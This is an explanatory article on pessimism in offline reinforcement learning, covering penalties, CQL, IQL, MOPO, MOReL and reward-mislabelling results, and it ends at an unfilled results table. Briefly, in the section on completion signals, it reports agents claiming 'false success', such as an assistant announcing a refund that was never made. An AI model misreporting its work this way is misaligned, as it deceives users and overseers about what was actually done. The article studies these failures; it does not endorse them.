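# When pessimism in learned values makes AI agents safer and when it misfires

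## What does it mean for a learned value to be pessimistic?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards how to act. Pessimism means lowering the agent's estimate of how good an action is when there is little evidence about that action. Researchers developed the technique for agents that learn from a fixed record of past behaviour, because these agents tend to overrate whatever the record barely covers. It has since attracted interest as a safety measure. The idea is that an agent will avoid unfamiliar things if it assigns low value to them, but whether this is true depends on how the agent estimates value and how its tasks end.

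### Values, and how an agent learns them

A warehouse robot carries parcels from a storeroom to a loading dock. Its *state* is its situation at a given moment (where it is, whether it holds a parcel). Its *actions* include driving forward, turning and putting the parcel down. After each action, the robot enters a new state and receives a number, the *reward*, which in this example is 1 when the parcel reaches the dock and 0 at every other step. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action.

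A *value* is the total reward expected over all future steps, rather than the reward for one step. V(s) is the total expected from state s, and Q(s, a) is the total expected from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The standard tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) includes a discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ set to 1, the robot's values are probabilities of delivery. If V is 0.7 at some junction, seven parcels in ten get from there to the dock.

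The robot need not finish a trip to learn from it, because the value of an action equals the reward it brings at once plus the value of wherever it leads:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · V(s′), averaged over the possible next states s′.

In Q-learning, a common method, the agent takes V(s′) to be the highest Q among the actions available in s′. It then nudges its old estimate of Q(s, a) towards the right-hand side. If its best estimate at the junction outside the storeroom is 0.7, then "drive to the junction" gets a target of 0 + 0.7, even though no parcel has arrived yet. Using one estimate to train another is called bootstrapping. It saves a lot of time, but any error in the estimate at the junction also passes into the estimate at the storeroom.

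### Learning from a log

Most agents learn online, by trying actions and observing the results. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that an agent's early experiments can harm people in clinical trials, online teaching or customer service, where people are part of the environment and nobody has an accurate simulator of them. In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), the agent instead learns a policy from a fixed dataset of past behaviour and tries nothing new during training. The states and actions in that dataset are its *data support*, and *coverage* is how well the dataset includes the states and actions that a given policy would visit. Steier (2025), in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an offline agent cannot improve the coverage its dataset provides.

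An agent that learns from a fixed log can overestimate its best option even when every number in the log is correct. Suppose three routes lead from the junction to the dock, half the parcels sent along each route arrive, and the log holds four trips on each. Over many such logs, the observed success rate of any one route would average 0.5, so it is a fair estimate. But the agent acts on the highest of the three rates, which would average about 0.71. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high because it often belongs to a route that did better than usual by chance.

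Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, use the name "optimizer's curse" for this, and show that errors in the two directions do not cost the same. When an agent picks the option x with the best estimate, its loss compared with the truly best option is at most

(the smallest, over all x, of: x's true shortfall + the amount by which x is underestimated) + (the largest overestimate of any x).

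One decent option with a fair score is enough to keep the first part small. The last part is small only if no option is badly overrated, and most real tasks have far more possible policies than data, with most of those policies being poor.

When the robot learns online, it takes the overrated route, parcels fail to arrive, and the estimate comes down. Offline, as Levine and colleagues explain, it can't try the route during training, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. Bootstrapping then makes the error worse, since each round of training builds on the inflated values of the last. Levine and colleagues reprint an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which an agent learned from a fixed dataset to control a simulated running robot. Its actual performance rose, then fell sharply as training went on, and giving it more data did not generally prevent the fall. In *A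 Tutorial*, Che (2025) describes worst cases in which such errors grow exponentially with the number of steps.

### Three routes and a penalty

Now suppose the log is uneven. The robot has nearly always used the main corridor, sometimes a side corridor, and the service lift four times. All four parcels it carried by lift arrived.

An agent that picks the highest observed mean takes the lift. Yet a lift that works only half the time would produce a run of four successes once in every sixteen such logs. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, subtract from each mean a penalty, written here as Γ, that shrinks as the number of trips N grows:

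Γ = √( ln(2A/δ) / 2N )

A is the number of actions and δ is the chance of error that the designer accepts. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of N independent observations is likely to differ from the true mean. With three routes and δ = 0.1, there is at least a 90% probability that all three true rates lie within Γ of the observed ones. The observed mean minus Γ is the *lower confidence bound*.

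| Route | Trips | Delivered | Mean | Penalty Γ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.10 | **0.60** |
| Side corridor | 50 | 39 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Service lift | 4 | 4 | **1.00** | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The pessimistic robot takes the main corridor, which has the lowest mean but the least bad plausible worst case. That may well be a mistake, because the side corridor could easily be better. The choice also depends on how strong the designer makes the penalty. If the designer halves every Γ, the side corridor scores highest, with 0.68 against 0.65 for the main corridor and 0.64 for the lift. With no penalty, the robot takes the lift.

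For an action that never occurs in the data, Rashidinejad and colleagues set the mean to 0 and the penalty to 1. This gives the action a lower bound of −1, which is below any reward possible in the task, so the agent avoids it whenever an action in the data has a higher bound.

They prove that the trap can occur in larger logs too. For any log of 500 records or more, there is a problem in which the best action supplies over 90% of the data, yet choosing the action with the highest mean still loses, on average, close to 0.3 out of a possible 1. Buckman and colleagues give a starker example, in which one action succeeds 99% of the time and appears in the log 10,000 times, while 999 other actions succeed 1% of the time and appear once each. At least one of the 999 will almost certainly have succeeded on its one try, so an agent with no penalty nearly always picks a terrible action, while an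 agent that chooses by lower bounds nearly always picks the good one.

### Four meanings of "conservative"

Papers in this field often call their methods conservative, and they do not all mean the same thing.

The table **penalises uncertain values**. The penalty is for *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more. If every count in the log were a thousand times larger, the lift's penalty would drop from 0.72 to about 0.02. If the lift still delivered 95% of its 4,000 parcels, the pessimistic robot would switch to it.

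**Staying close to a reference policy** can look similar from outside. The agent receives a penalty for departing from the behaviour in the log, or from another policy its designers trust, however much evidence there is about the outcome. At its most extreme, this is *behaviour cloning*, which copies the recorded actions and ignores the rewards. In the thousandfold log the lift still accounts for under 2% of trips, so the penalty for preferring it is the same as before. For this reason, Buckman and colleagues find that such methods may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. They also show that a closeness penalty is an uncertainty penalty that uses the crudest possible measure of uncertainty. Its attraction was practical because, in their view, nobody in 2020 had a sound way to compute the uncertainty of a neural network, whereas programmers could implement closeness to past behaviour.

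**Planning for the worst plausible world** means keeping a set of environments that might be the real one and choosing the policy whose worst result across the set is best. Buckman and colleagues note that when the set comes from the data, through bounds like Hoeffding's, this is exactly equivalent to penalising uncertain values. A designer can also fix the set by hand ("assume the lift may jam on one trip in five"), and it then does not shrink however many trips succeed.

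**Disliking known randomness** is ordinary risk aversion, which doesn't depend on having thin evidence. Suppose thousands of trips show that the main corridor always takes two minutes, while the side corridor takes one minute or three with equal chance. The averages match and the evidence is plentiful, so a pessimistic robot has no reason to prefer either, but a risk-averse one takes the main corridor. The lift's four trips show no variation, yet it has the largest penalty in the table because four trips are so little evidence.

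The term "pessimism" is best reserved for lowering a learned value because there is little evidence for it. A rule that keeps an agent close to past behaviour often has the same effect, but it can continue to restrain the agent long after enough evidence has been collected.

### How a task ends

Bootstrapping needs a value for the next state, which is a problem when there is no next state. One complete run of a task is an *episode*, and its record can stop in two different ways.

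*Termination* means the task has ended and no further reward follows, for example because the parcel is on the dock or has fallen down the stairs. Jiang and Xie model it as a state that loops back to itself forever with reward 0. *Truncation* means a time limit cut off the record while the task could have continued. For tasks with no natural deadline, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) sets the learning target to r at a termination and to r + γ · V(s′) at every other step, including timeouts.

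Suppose the recorder switches off after five minutes, when the robot is a metre from the dock and V is 0.95. The last step gets a target of 0.95 if the cutoff is treated as a truncation, but 0 if it is treated as a termination, which teaches the robot that driving up to the dock is worthless. Truncations are easy to handle incorrectly in code. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast routines for this kind of calculation, requires the continuation value at a truncation to be supplied separately, because the next entry in memory belongs to a different episode.

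Whether an episode is terminated or truncated also affects how the agent behaves. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used software library for training environments, gives the example of a race. If the race terminates after the last lap, a car may cross the line on course for a crash, since the crash will never happen. If the record is truncated there, the agent has to drive as though the race continued. Pardo and colleagues saw both patterns in a simulated hopping robot. When it was trained to get as far as possible in a fixed time and told how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward at the end and fall. When it was trained on episodes of only 200 steps, with the cuts handled as truncations, it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

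The value after termination is zero by definition, so it involves no uncertainty and needs no pessimistic penalty, while every estimate of a continuing future may carry one.

Some agents can end an episode by taking a *stop action*. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommended one, called "DONE", for robots that search for a place or object, so that a robot that just happens to pass its goal gets no credit. In *Learning to Terminate in Object Navigation* (2023), an episode ends when the agent chooses "Done" or when it reaches a maximum length, so a single log can contain both episodes the agent ended and episodes the limit cut off.

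A stop action is also one kind of *completion signal*, meaning whatever the training or monitoring system takes as evidence that the task is done. The warehouse might rely on the robot's own "delivered" message or on a scale under the dock, neither of which proves that the parcel was delivered. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, therefore score the state of the world and the agent's final report separately. An agent told to switch on a lamp may do so and move on without noticing, or may report success when the lamp is still off. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term *false success* for a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts, such as an airline assistant announcing a refund that is not in the database.

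At the junction, pessimism turned the robot away from a barely tested lift and towards a corridor route by which it delivers seven parcels in ten. That outcome was reasonable largely because the corridor was a decent alternative. If the well-documented option had been to wait by the wall, call a warehouse worker or send the "delivered" message, the same penalty on the lift could have pushed the robot towards that instead. Pessimism makes unfamiliar futures look bad, so its effect on any agent trained this way depends on what the familiar alternative is.

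## How do algorithms build pessimism in, and what is proved about them?

The warehouse robot chose among three routes at one junction, so a count of past trips was enough to set each penalty. Most tasks take many steps and have too many states to count visits to each one. An algorithm therefore has to carry its penalties backwards through bootstrapping, and usually has to replace the count with something a neural network can supply. Researchers have found several ways to do this, and their proofs cover some much better than others.

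### Subtracting a penalty at every step

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse the most direct construction, pessimistic value iteration. It applies to tasks with a fixed number of steps, each paying a reward between 0 and 1, and it works backwards from the end:

1. Set the value after the last step to 0.
2. For every state and action at the current step, use the log to estimate the reward plus the average value of the next state.
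3. Subtract the penalty Γ(s, a).
4. Clip the result so that it lies between 0 and the number of steps left, since no policy can earn more than that.
5. Take the highest score in each state as V(s), and repeat from item 2 for the step before.

Γ must be large enough that, with high probability, every estimate from item 2 is within Γ of the correct answer, for all states, actions and steps at once. When a task is small enough to count how often each action occurs in each state, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) makes Γ proportional to 1/√n, where n is that count. An action that never occurs in a state gets the same penalty as one that occurs once. For larger tasks, Jin and colleagues describe each state and action by a list of numerical features and assume that rewards and transitions are linear in those features. Γ is then small for any state and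 action whose features are similar to those of many logged steps, even if the log never contains that action in that state.

Researchers have long used the same quantity in online learning, where agents often add it to their estimates as a bonus that encourages them to try things they know little about. Jin and colleagues subtract it in offline learning, where agents can't try things.

For the robot, the procedure starts at the junction, whose value is 0.60, the main corridor's lower bound. One step earlier, in the storeroom, the action is "drive to the junction". It has always led to the junction in the log, but the log is finite, so suppose the action has a penalty of 0.08. Its score is then 0.60 − 0.08 = 0.52. The penalties add up along the route, so a long route through states that rarely appear in the log loses a little more value at each step.

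### Why one good policy in the log is enough

The main theorem about this procedure bounds how much less reward the learned policy can earn than the best policy.

The procedure lowers every estimate by at least its possible error, so the learned policy's score is no higher than the reward it will really earn. The learned policy also has the best score of any policy, because the procedure picks the highest-scoring action in every state. Now take any other policy for comparison. At each step, its score can fall short of the truth by at most 2Γ: the estimate may itself be up to Γ too low, and the procedure then subtracts another Γ. Put together, this gives

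true value of the learned policy ≥ true value of the comparison policy − 2 × (the sum of Γ along the comparison policy's own path, on average).

Jin and colleagues state the result for the best policy, but the same argument limits the loss relative to any policy. If the main corridor is the best route, the robot loses at most 2 × (0.08 + 0.10) = 0.36 deliveries per trip by following its pessimistic scores. It loses at most 0.56 compared with taking the side corridor, and at most 1.60 compared with taking the lift. The limit for the lift guarantees nothing, because the robot cannot lose more than one delivery per trip.

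The 0.36 does not depend on how little data the log has on the lift. The bound against a well-documented good option stays the same however many poorly tested bad options the log contains. Researchers call this requirement single-policy coverage, because the data need to cover only one good policy. Much of the earlier theory assumed that the log covered everything the agent might consider, which Jin and colleagues point out is often untrue in practice. An agent without a penalty does need something close to that broader coverage, because it may choose any option whose value is badly overestimated.

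When the log covers the best policy's path well, the bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded episodes, so halving it takes four times as much data. When the log covers that path poorly, no algorithm can guarantee a small loss. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) constructs a chain of states with the reward at the far end and a log that shows the right action in almost none of them. Any agent trained on that log, pessimistic or not, has to guess in most states, and it takes so long to reach the reward that discounting leaves it worth almost nothing.

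All of this depends on a valid Γ, which is usually unavailable for a neural network, so practical methods use a substitute.

### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do without an uncertainty estimate altogether. Their method, CQL, adds a term to the usual training objective, which then becomes:

minimise α · (average Q over actions drawn from μ − average Q over logged actions) + ½ · (squared gap between Q and its usual target)

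The number α sets the strength of the extra term. The practical version concentrates μ, a distribution over actions, on the actions with the highest current Q. Training therefore pushes Q down hardest for those actions, while pushing it back up for logged actions.

If the agent stores its values in a table, the result of one round has an exact form:

new Q(s, a) = target − α · ( μ(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1 )

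Here π_β(a|s) is the share of logged visits to state s on which the robot took action a. Suppose a junction has two exits, the robot took the corridor on 90% of logged visits, μ gives each exit equal weight, and α is 0.05.

| Exit | Share of log | Share in μ | Target | Correction | New Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 90% | 50% | 0.70 | +0.02 | **0.72** |
| Lift | 10% | 50% | **0.80** | −0.20 | 0.60 |

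The lift ends up with the lower value even though its target was higher. If the shares in the log were swapped and the targets stayed the same, the lift would end up at 0.82 and the corridor at 0.50. The correction also grows as the agent favours the rare action more. If μ puts 90% of its weight on the lift, the lift loses 0.40 instead of 0.20.

The corridor's new value is slightly above its target, so CQL does not make every value pessimistic. Kumar and colleagues prove that the *average* value under the agent's policy is below the true average if α is large enough. In the example, the average for a policy that uses each exit half the time falls from 0.75 to 0.66. They also prove that a simpler version, without the upward push, makes every value a lower bound, but in their experiments it underestimated values more than necessary.

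The formula uses each action's share of the log, not the number of times it was tried. So a log with 90 corridor trips and 10 lift trips gives the same correction as one with 90,000 and 10,000, although the larger log leaves hardly any doubt about the lift. Kumar and colleagues show that the α needed for a lower bound shrinks as data accumulate, so a designer could lower it as the log grows. In their experiments, they either fixed α or let the program tune it automatically. They also prove that CQL is equivalent to maximising the reward in the world as recorded in the log minus α times a measure of how far the policy departs from past behaviour. With α fixed, CQL is therefore closer to a rule for staying near a reference policy than to a penalty for thin evidence.

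CQL does have an advantage over methods that constrain only the policy. Kumar and colleagues trained an agent with one such method on expert recordings of a simulated hopping robot. The values of random actions rose above those of the expert's actions, the gap kept growing, and the agent's performance eventually collapsed. With CQL, they stayed below. CQL also did well with little data. Using 1% of the recorded play from the Atari game Q\*bert, it scored about 14,000, while the best earlier method scored under 400. With 10% of the data, the margins were smaller, and an earlier method did better on two of the five games.

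### Implicit Q-learning

Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum value over all actions in the next state, including actions absent from the log, which produce the worst overestimates. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid this by never evaluating actions outside the log. Their method, IQL, has three parts.

It first fits V(s) to the Q-values of the logged actions, using a lopsided average called an expectile. The fit minimises squared errors, with weight τ on errors where Q is above V and 1 − τ on errors where Q is below. With τ = 0.5 this is the ordinary mean, which is 0.71 in the two-exit example, where nine trips in ten have a value of 0.70 and one in ten has 0.80. With τ = 0.9 the expectile is 0.75, and with τ = 0.99 it is 0.79. As τ approaches 1, the expectile approaches 0.80, the value of the best action *in the log*, and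 actions outside the log cannot affect it.

IQL then trains Q(s, a) towards r + γ · V(s′) with an ordinary squared error. Kostrikov and colleagues keep the two steps separate because applying the lopsided average directly to outcomes would mistake luck for a good action. Taking a lift that jams half the time would look excellent, because the successful trips would get extra weight. With separate steps, Q averages over good and bad luck, and V then favours the better actions.

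Finally, the agent imitates the logged actions, weighting each by exp(β · (Q − V)) so that it copies better-than-usual actions more often. With β = 0, this is behaviour cloning.

None of these three steps depends on how many times an action appears in the log. If the agent fits its values exactly to the success rates in the original three-route log, the imitation step gives the lift a probability of 1.6% at β = 0 and 3.6% at β = 3. At β = 20 the probability rises to 78%, even though the lift's success rate comes from only four parcels. An action's rarity in the log therefore makes the agent unlikely to choose it only while imitation is strong. The practical version trains two Q-networks and uses the lower of their two values, which adds a little caution.

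IQL is hardly pessimistic by the definition used here, because it restricts which actions the agent considers without lowering the value of poorly documented ones. The restriction is still very useful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the key lesson of IQL as being able to improve without maximising over unsupported actions. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, IQL approaches the best policy that uses only actions from the log. It can also join the good parts of several mediocre recordings into a route that no single recording contains.

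### Penalties inside a learned model

CQL and IQL learn values directly from the log. Other methods first learn a model of the environment, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then train the agent on the model's predictions. The agent may then learn to favour actions that work better in the model than in the real environment.

MOPO, by Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), charges the agent for entering such places. The agent trains in the learned model with the reward

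r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u(s, a) is an upper limit on the model's error for that step. The size of λ follows from asking how much a wrong prediction can matter. If rewards never exceed r_max, no state can be worth more than r_max/(1 − γ), so an error of size u in the predicted next state can distort the value by at most γ · r_max/(1 − γ) · u. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, this makes λ equal to 99, and a model error of just 1% cancels the largest reward a step can pay.

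If u is an upper limit on the model error, Yu and colleagues can prove the same kind of guarantee as for pessimistic value iteration. The learned policy earns at least what any comparison policy earns, minus 2λ times the model error along the path that comparison policy takes in the learned model.

In the program Yu and colleagues ran, u is the largest standard deviation predicted by any of several separately trained models, and the designer tunes λ. They acknowledge that this u has no theoretical guarantee. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) identifies it as a measure of randomness in the world, and notes that later work tried alternatives based on an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same data. Randomness can be high where data are plentiful and low where they are scarce, so it is a poor measure of how much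 data the models had.

MOPO's results were uneven. In one test, Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the reward function to reward jumping. MOPO scored about 4,000, more than twice the best episode in the data, while the best of the methods that held the agent near past behaviour scored about 1,070. Penalising uncertainty instead of novelty helped here because it lets the agent do something new where the model is reliable. But on a mixture of expert and mediocre hopping data, MOPO scored 24, against 112 for plain behaviour cloning and 56 for the same method with no penalty. In theory, a pessimistic agent should do about as well as whoever produced the log, but with this stand-in for u it sometimes does far worse.

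MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, uses a hard boundary instead of a gradual penalty. It labels each state-action pair "known" if the model is reliable there and "unknown" otherwise. In the practical version, four models predict the next state, and a pair is unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a threshold. An unknown pair sends the agent to an artificial state named HALT, which it can never leave.

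In the formal definition, the agent receives a reward of −κ at every step in HALT, so entering it gives a total discounted reward of −κ/(1 − γ). The proofs set κ to the largest possible reward, R_max, which makes entering HALT as bad as anything that could happen to the agent. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the total is −100. In the experiments, Kidambi and colleagues instead ended the simulated episode on reaching HALT and gave a single fixed negative reward, equal to the lowest reward in the data minus an amount between 30 and 200. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a third variant, in which the final state gives zero reward.

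A penalty of zero can be enough if the task rewards progress, because the agent then loses the reward it would have received by continuing. Kidambi and colleagues used a penalty of zero to study how strict the threshold should be on the hopping task. They set the threshold as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the log.

| Threshold | Value in the pessimistic model | Real value |
|---|---|---|
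| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1.0 | 3,543 | **3,596** |
| 5.0 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No boundary | 3,656 | 2,810 |

With no boundary, the model predicts a reward of 3,656 but the robot gets 2,810, which is the overestimation that pessimism is meant to correct. With the strictest boundary, the estimate is safely low, but the robot performs worst. Kidambi and colleagues attribute this to constant sudden endings, which make training slow and erratic. They also caution that they tested the size of the penalty only on tasks like these, where reward comes mostly from moving forward.

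MOReL's bound on the loss against a comparison policy depends mainly on when that policy would first reach an unknown step. If this happens at step T, the corresponding part of the bound shrinks as γ^T. With γ = 0.99, that part is 37% of its full size at T = 100 and under 1% at T = 500. Yu and colleagues note that MOPO's gradual penalty lets the agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, whereas MOReL ends the episode at the first unknown step.

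### Ensembles and worst-case worlds

Designers can also apply an ensemble directly to values by training several Q-networks from different starting points and using the lowest prediction, or the average minus some multiple of the spread. The networks should agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are thin, but this isn't guaranteed, because they can all make the same mistake. When Kumar and colleagues compared predicted values with actual ones on three tasks, taking the lowest value in an ensemble still tended to overestimate, while CQL's predictions were below the actual values on all three.

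Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, place most of these methods in one framework, planning for the worst plausible world:

choose π to maximise ( the lowest value of π over all plausible models m )

On this view, the methods differ in which models they treat as plausible and in how strictly they assume the worst one. MOReL fits the description almost exactly. For an unknown step, no outcome can be ruled out from the log, so in the worst plausible world the agent receives −R_max forever, which is the reward HALT gives in the formal definition. MOPO's penalty, λu, is the largest loss that a model error of size u could cause. Ni and colleagues call such penalties a "soft" form of the same robustness.

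CQL fits the view of pessimism as worst-case planning less well. A hundred times more data, in the same proportions, should rule out many plausible models, yet CQL's correction stays the same unless somebody lowers α. The worst-case view also makes it clear that planning for the worst case is a choice, and Ni and colleagues argue for averaging over the plausible models instead.

### Is pessimism really the optimal rule?

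Jin and colleagues prove that, in their linear setting, no method can improve on pessimistic value iteration by more than a factor that depends on the number of features and steps. But Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, show that whether offline agents should be pessimistic depends heavily on how one measures performance.

They study a single choice among k options, a setting known as a bandit, where the log holds nᵢ trials of option i. The agent picks the option with the highest index:

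observed mean + c / √nᵢ

A negative c gives the pessimistic rule from the three-route table. With c = 0, the agent takes the option with the highest mean, and with a positive c it is optimistic and gives extra credit to options with few trials. Xiao and colleagues fix the trial counts and judge each rule on the problem where it does worst. They find that all of these rules are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no other rule can improve on their worst case by more than that factor, provided c is not too large in either direction. This includes optimistic rules, even though optimism seems absurd offline, where the agent never gets to explore. The worst-case losses of all these rules shrink roughly as one over the square root of the smallest count.

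The rules have equal worst cases because, for each of them, there is a possible environment where the result depends on the least-tested option. The pessimistic robot does badly if the lift never fails, and the optimistic one does badly if the lift usually jams and the four successes were luck. No rule comes close to the best possible result on every problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that any rule that is optimal in one environment loses arbitrarily more than the best strategy in some other environment.

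Xiao and colleagues conclude that their results challenge earlier claims by Jin and colleagues, and by Buckman and colleagues, that pessimism is the optimal choice. The theorems are compatible, because Jin and colleagues bound the loss by how well the log covers the best option, and Xiao and colleagues allow cases where the log barely covers it.

Outside the worst case, the rules succeed under different conditions. A pessimistic agent does well if the log thoroughly documents at least one good option. An optimistic agent does well if the log thoroughly documents every option that is worse than some good one, since it might otherwise choose a bad option because it has few records. Choosing the option with the highest mean is reliable only when both conditions hold. In practice, people who keep logs tend to repeat what works, which favours pessimism. A log made up mostly of thoroughly documented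 failures favours optimism, because a pessimistic agent will choose the best-documented failure.

Xiao and colleagues also consider a log that heavily covers m of the k options, chosen at random. The pessimistic rule then has the better bound with probability at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. This minimum is one half when the log heavily covers one option out of two, but more than 99% when it heavily covers five out of ten. In their simulations with 100 options, each rule won clearly in some cases, depending on how they generated the log.

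To justify a preference for pessimism, Xiao and colleagues use a weighted loss, which is the agent's loss on a problem divided by how hard it is to predict the value of the best option. This difficulty is roughly 1/√n when the best option has been tried n times. Suppose an agent loses 0.3. If the best option was tried 10,000 times, the difficulty is about 0.01 and the weighted loss is about 30. If it was tried once, the difficulty is about 1 and the weighted loss is about 0.3. Xiao and colleagues show that the pessimistic rule is optimal by this weighted criterion because its loss stays comparable to the difficulty on every problem.

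The criterion penalizes an agent for missing a good option only if the log covers that option well. This is reasonable for a hospital or factory whose current practice is decent and whose main worry is that an agent will abandon it for an option that only looked better by chance. It is much less reasonable where current practice is poor and the purpose of training an agent is to find something better.

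### Loss of reward, not harm

Every bound in this section limits a loss of *reward*. Jin and colleagues assume that the rewards in the log come from the task's true reward function. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that MOPO and MOReL both assume a known reward function, and wrong reward labels raise a separate question. Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL offers "safe policy improvement", a technical term meaning that, with high probability, the new policy's total reward is at most a small amount below that of the policy that produced the log.

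Suppose the robot struck a worker's foot on 30 of its 200 trips down the main corridor, and the log recorded only whether the parcel arrived. The injuries would change neither the corridor's mean of 0.70 nor its penalty of 0.10. Every further trip, with or without an injury, would shrink the penalty and make the corridor more attractive to a pessimistic agent. The lift's penalty is the same whether the lift is dangerous or merely unfamiliar.

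If a designer subtracts a penalty for each injury from the reward, the theorems' bounds apply to the combined total. They still limit only its average, so an agent may accept more injuries in return for more deliveries. The designer's reward labels determine how many extra deliveries offset each injury.

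## Does pessimism keep an agent safe when its reward is wrong?

The guarantees for pessimistic agents assume that the log contains the true rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues broke this assumption by replacing every reward in standard datasets with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They then trained ordinary offline algorithms on the altered data.

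One task was to make a simulated hopping robot move forward as fast as it could without falling. An agent trained on negated rewards, which ought to teach it to stand still or fall over, stayed up for 998 of 1,000 steps on average. Its training dataset contained mediocre hopping, in runs that lasted only 457 steps. The agent scored 91.5, on a scale where an expert scores about 100, while the same algorithm scored 84.8 with the true rewards.

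Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with the way people usually collect data. The same algorithm can do badly on data collected differently.

### How the data can stand in for a reward

Jiang and Xie describe pessimism as a principle that encourages an agent to stay within the current data distribution. Li and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent behaves almost as if its designer had set it the following problem:

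maximise the labelled reward, subject to never taking a step outside the data support.

Nobody writes this constraint into the algorithm. It follows from how the algorithm treats missing information. The log fixes the reward for every recorded step and leaves the reward for all other steps open. The proof applies to algorithms whose policy does well for every way of filling in those missing rewards, down to some very low number −R. One way of filling them in gives the agent a total of

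labelled reward − λ × (number of steps outside the data),

with later steps discounted as usual. If λ is large, a policy can only do well by this measure if it almost never leaves the data. Li and colleagues call the resulting tendency a "survival instinct", where survival means only that the agent remains among recorded states and actions.

The argument holds only if at least one policy can stay inside the data indefinitely, since otherwise every policy eventually incurs the penalty. The penalty R must also be large enough. The required value is K/δ + 2, where δ is how much straying the designer tolerates and K bounds how much labelled reward a policy could gain by straying that much. Halving δ therefore roughly doubles the required penalty. The proof covers MOReL, MOPO with a large enough penalty, and the lower-confidence-bound method of Rashidinejad and colleagues, among others, but not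 CQL or IQL.

An agent that stays inside the data may still behave badly there. To rule this out, the log needs what Li and colleagues call *positive data bias*. Take every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem for some wrong reward, and measure how far it falls short of the best policy by the true reward. If the largest shortfall is ε, the log is 1/ε-positively biased for those wrong rewards. The theorem then says that, with high probability,

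true value of the best policy − true value of the learned policy ≤ ε + a term that shrinks with more data and more pessimism.

Pessimism also limits the probability that the agent ever leaves the logged data. So the agent does well if either the reward labels are right or the logged data has a strong positive bias.

The definition of bias comes close to assuming the theorem's conclusion, so the theorem is useful only if a designer can recognise a log with a small ε in advance. Li and colleagues describe two kinds of such logs. The first is produced entirely by the best possible policy. Its bias is infinite, because an agent can stay inside the data only by doing what that policy did. The second has a *length bias*, meaning that longer recorded runs are also better runs. This often happens when people stop a run as soon as something goes wrong.

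Expert data do not always have a positive bias. Suppose an expert driver makes a serious mistake at random once in a thousand turns. A behaviour-cloning agent makes the mistake about as rarely as the expert does. But the mistake is in the data support, so an agent trained on bad reward labels may choose it at every turn.

### The key and the lava

A small grid world shows how length bias works. The agent must reach a key, which is worth +1, and avoid lava, which is worth −1. Every other move is worth −0.01, and a run lasts 20 steps. The log holds 100 copies of the best route to the key and 400 copies of a route that touches the lava. Li and colleagues stopped each recording when the agent touched the lava, but if the agent reached the key, they let it stay there until the end of the run.

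Behaviour cloning copies the more common route, walks into the lava and scores −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration, the step-by-step procedure from the previous section, gets the best possible score, 0.92, whether the rewards are true, zero, random or negated.

With negated labels, touching the lava pays +1 and reaching the key costs 1. But the algorithm also gives a very low value to any state where the log has no next action, and the recordings stop at the lava. Suppose that value is −10. Ignoring the small step costs, the two routes score:

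- lava: 1 − 10 = −9
- key: −1 + 0 = −1

The agent goes to the key. If the value for a missing future were only −1, the lava would score 0 and the agent would go there instead. In their runs, Li and colleagues set this value below the lowest total possible with the labels they used.

The agent can walk through the lava in this world and carry on, but it avoids the lava because the people who made the log stopped recording there. Behaviour cloning fails because it accounts for only the next step. Every action it copies is in the log, but together those actions lead to a place where the log ends.

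### Results on robot tasks

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, including about 6,600 trial runs for choosing settings. They used 15 datasets of simulated walking and running from the D4RL benchmark and 15 sets of robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. The table gives some of the D4RL scores for ATAC, an algorithm that trains a policy against the most unfavourable value estimate consistent with the logged data.

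| Dataset | Average in the data | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
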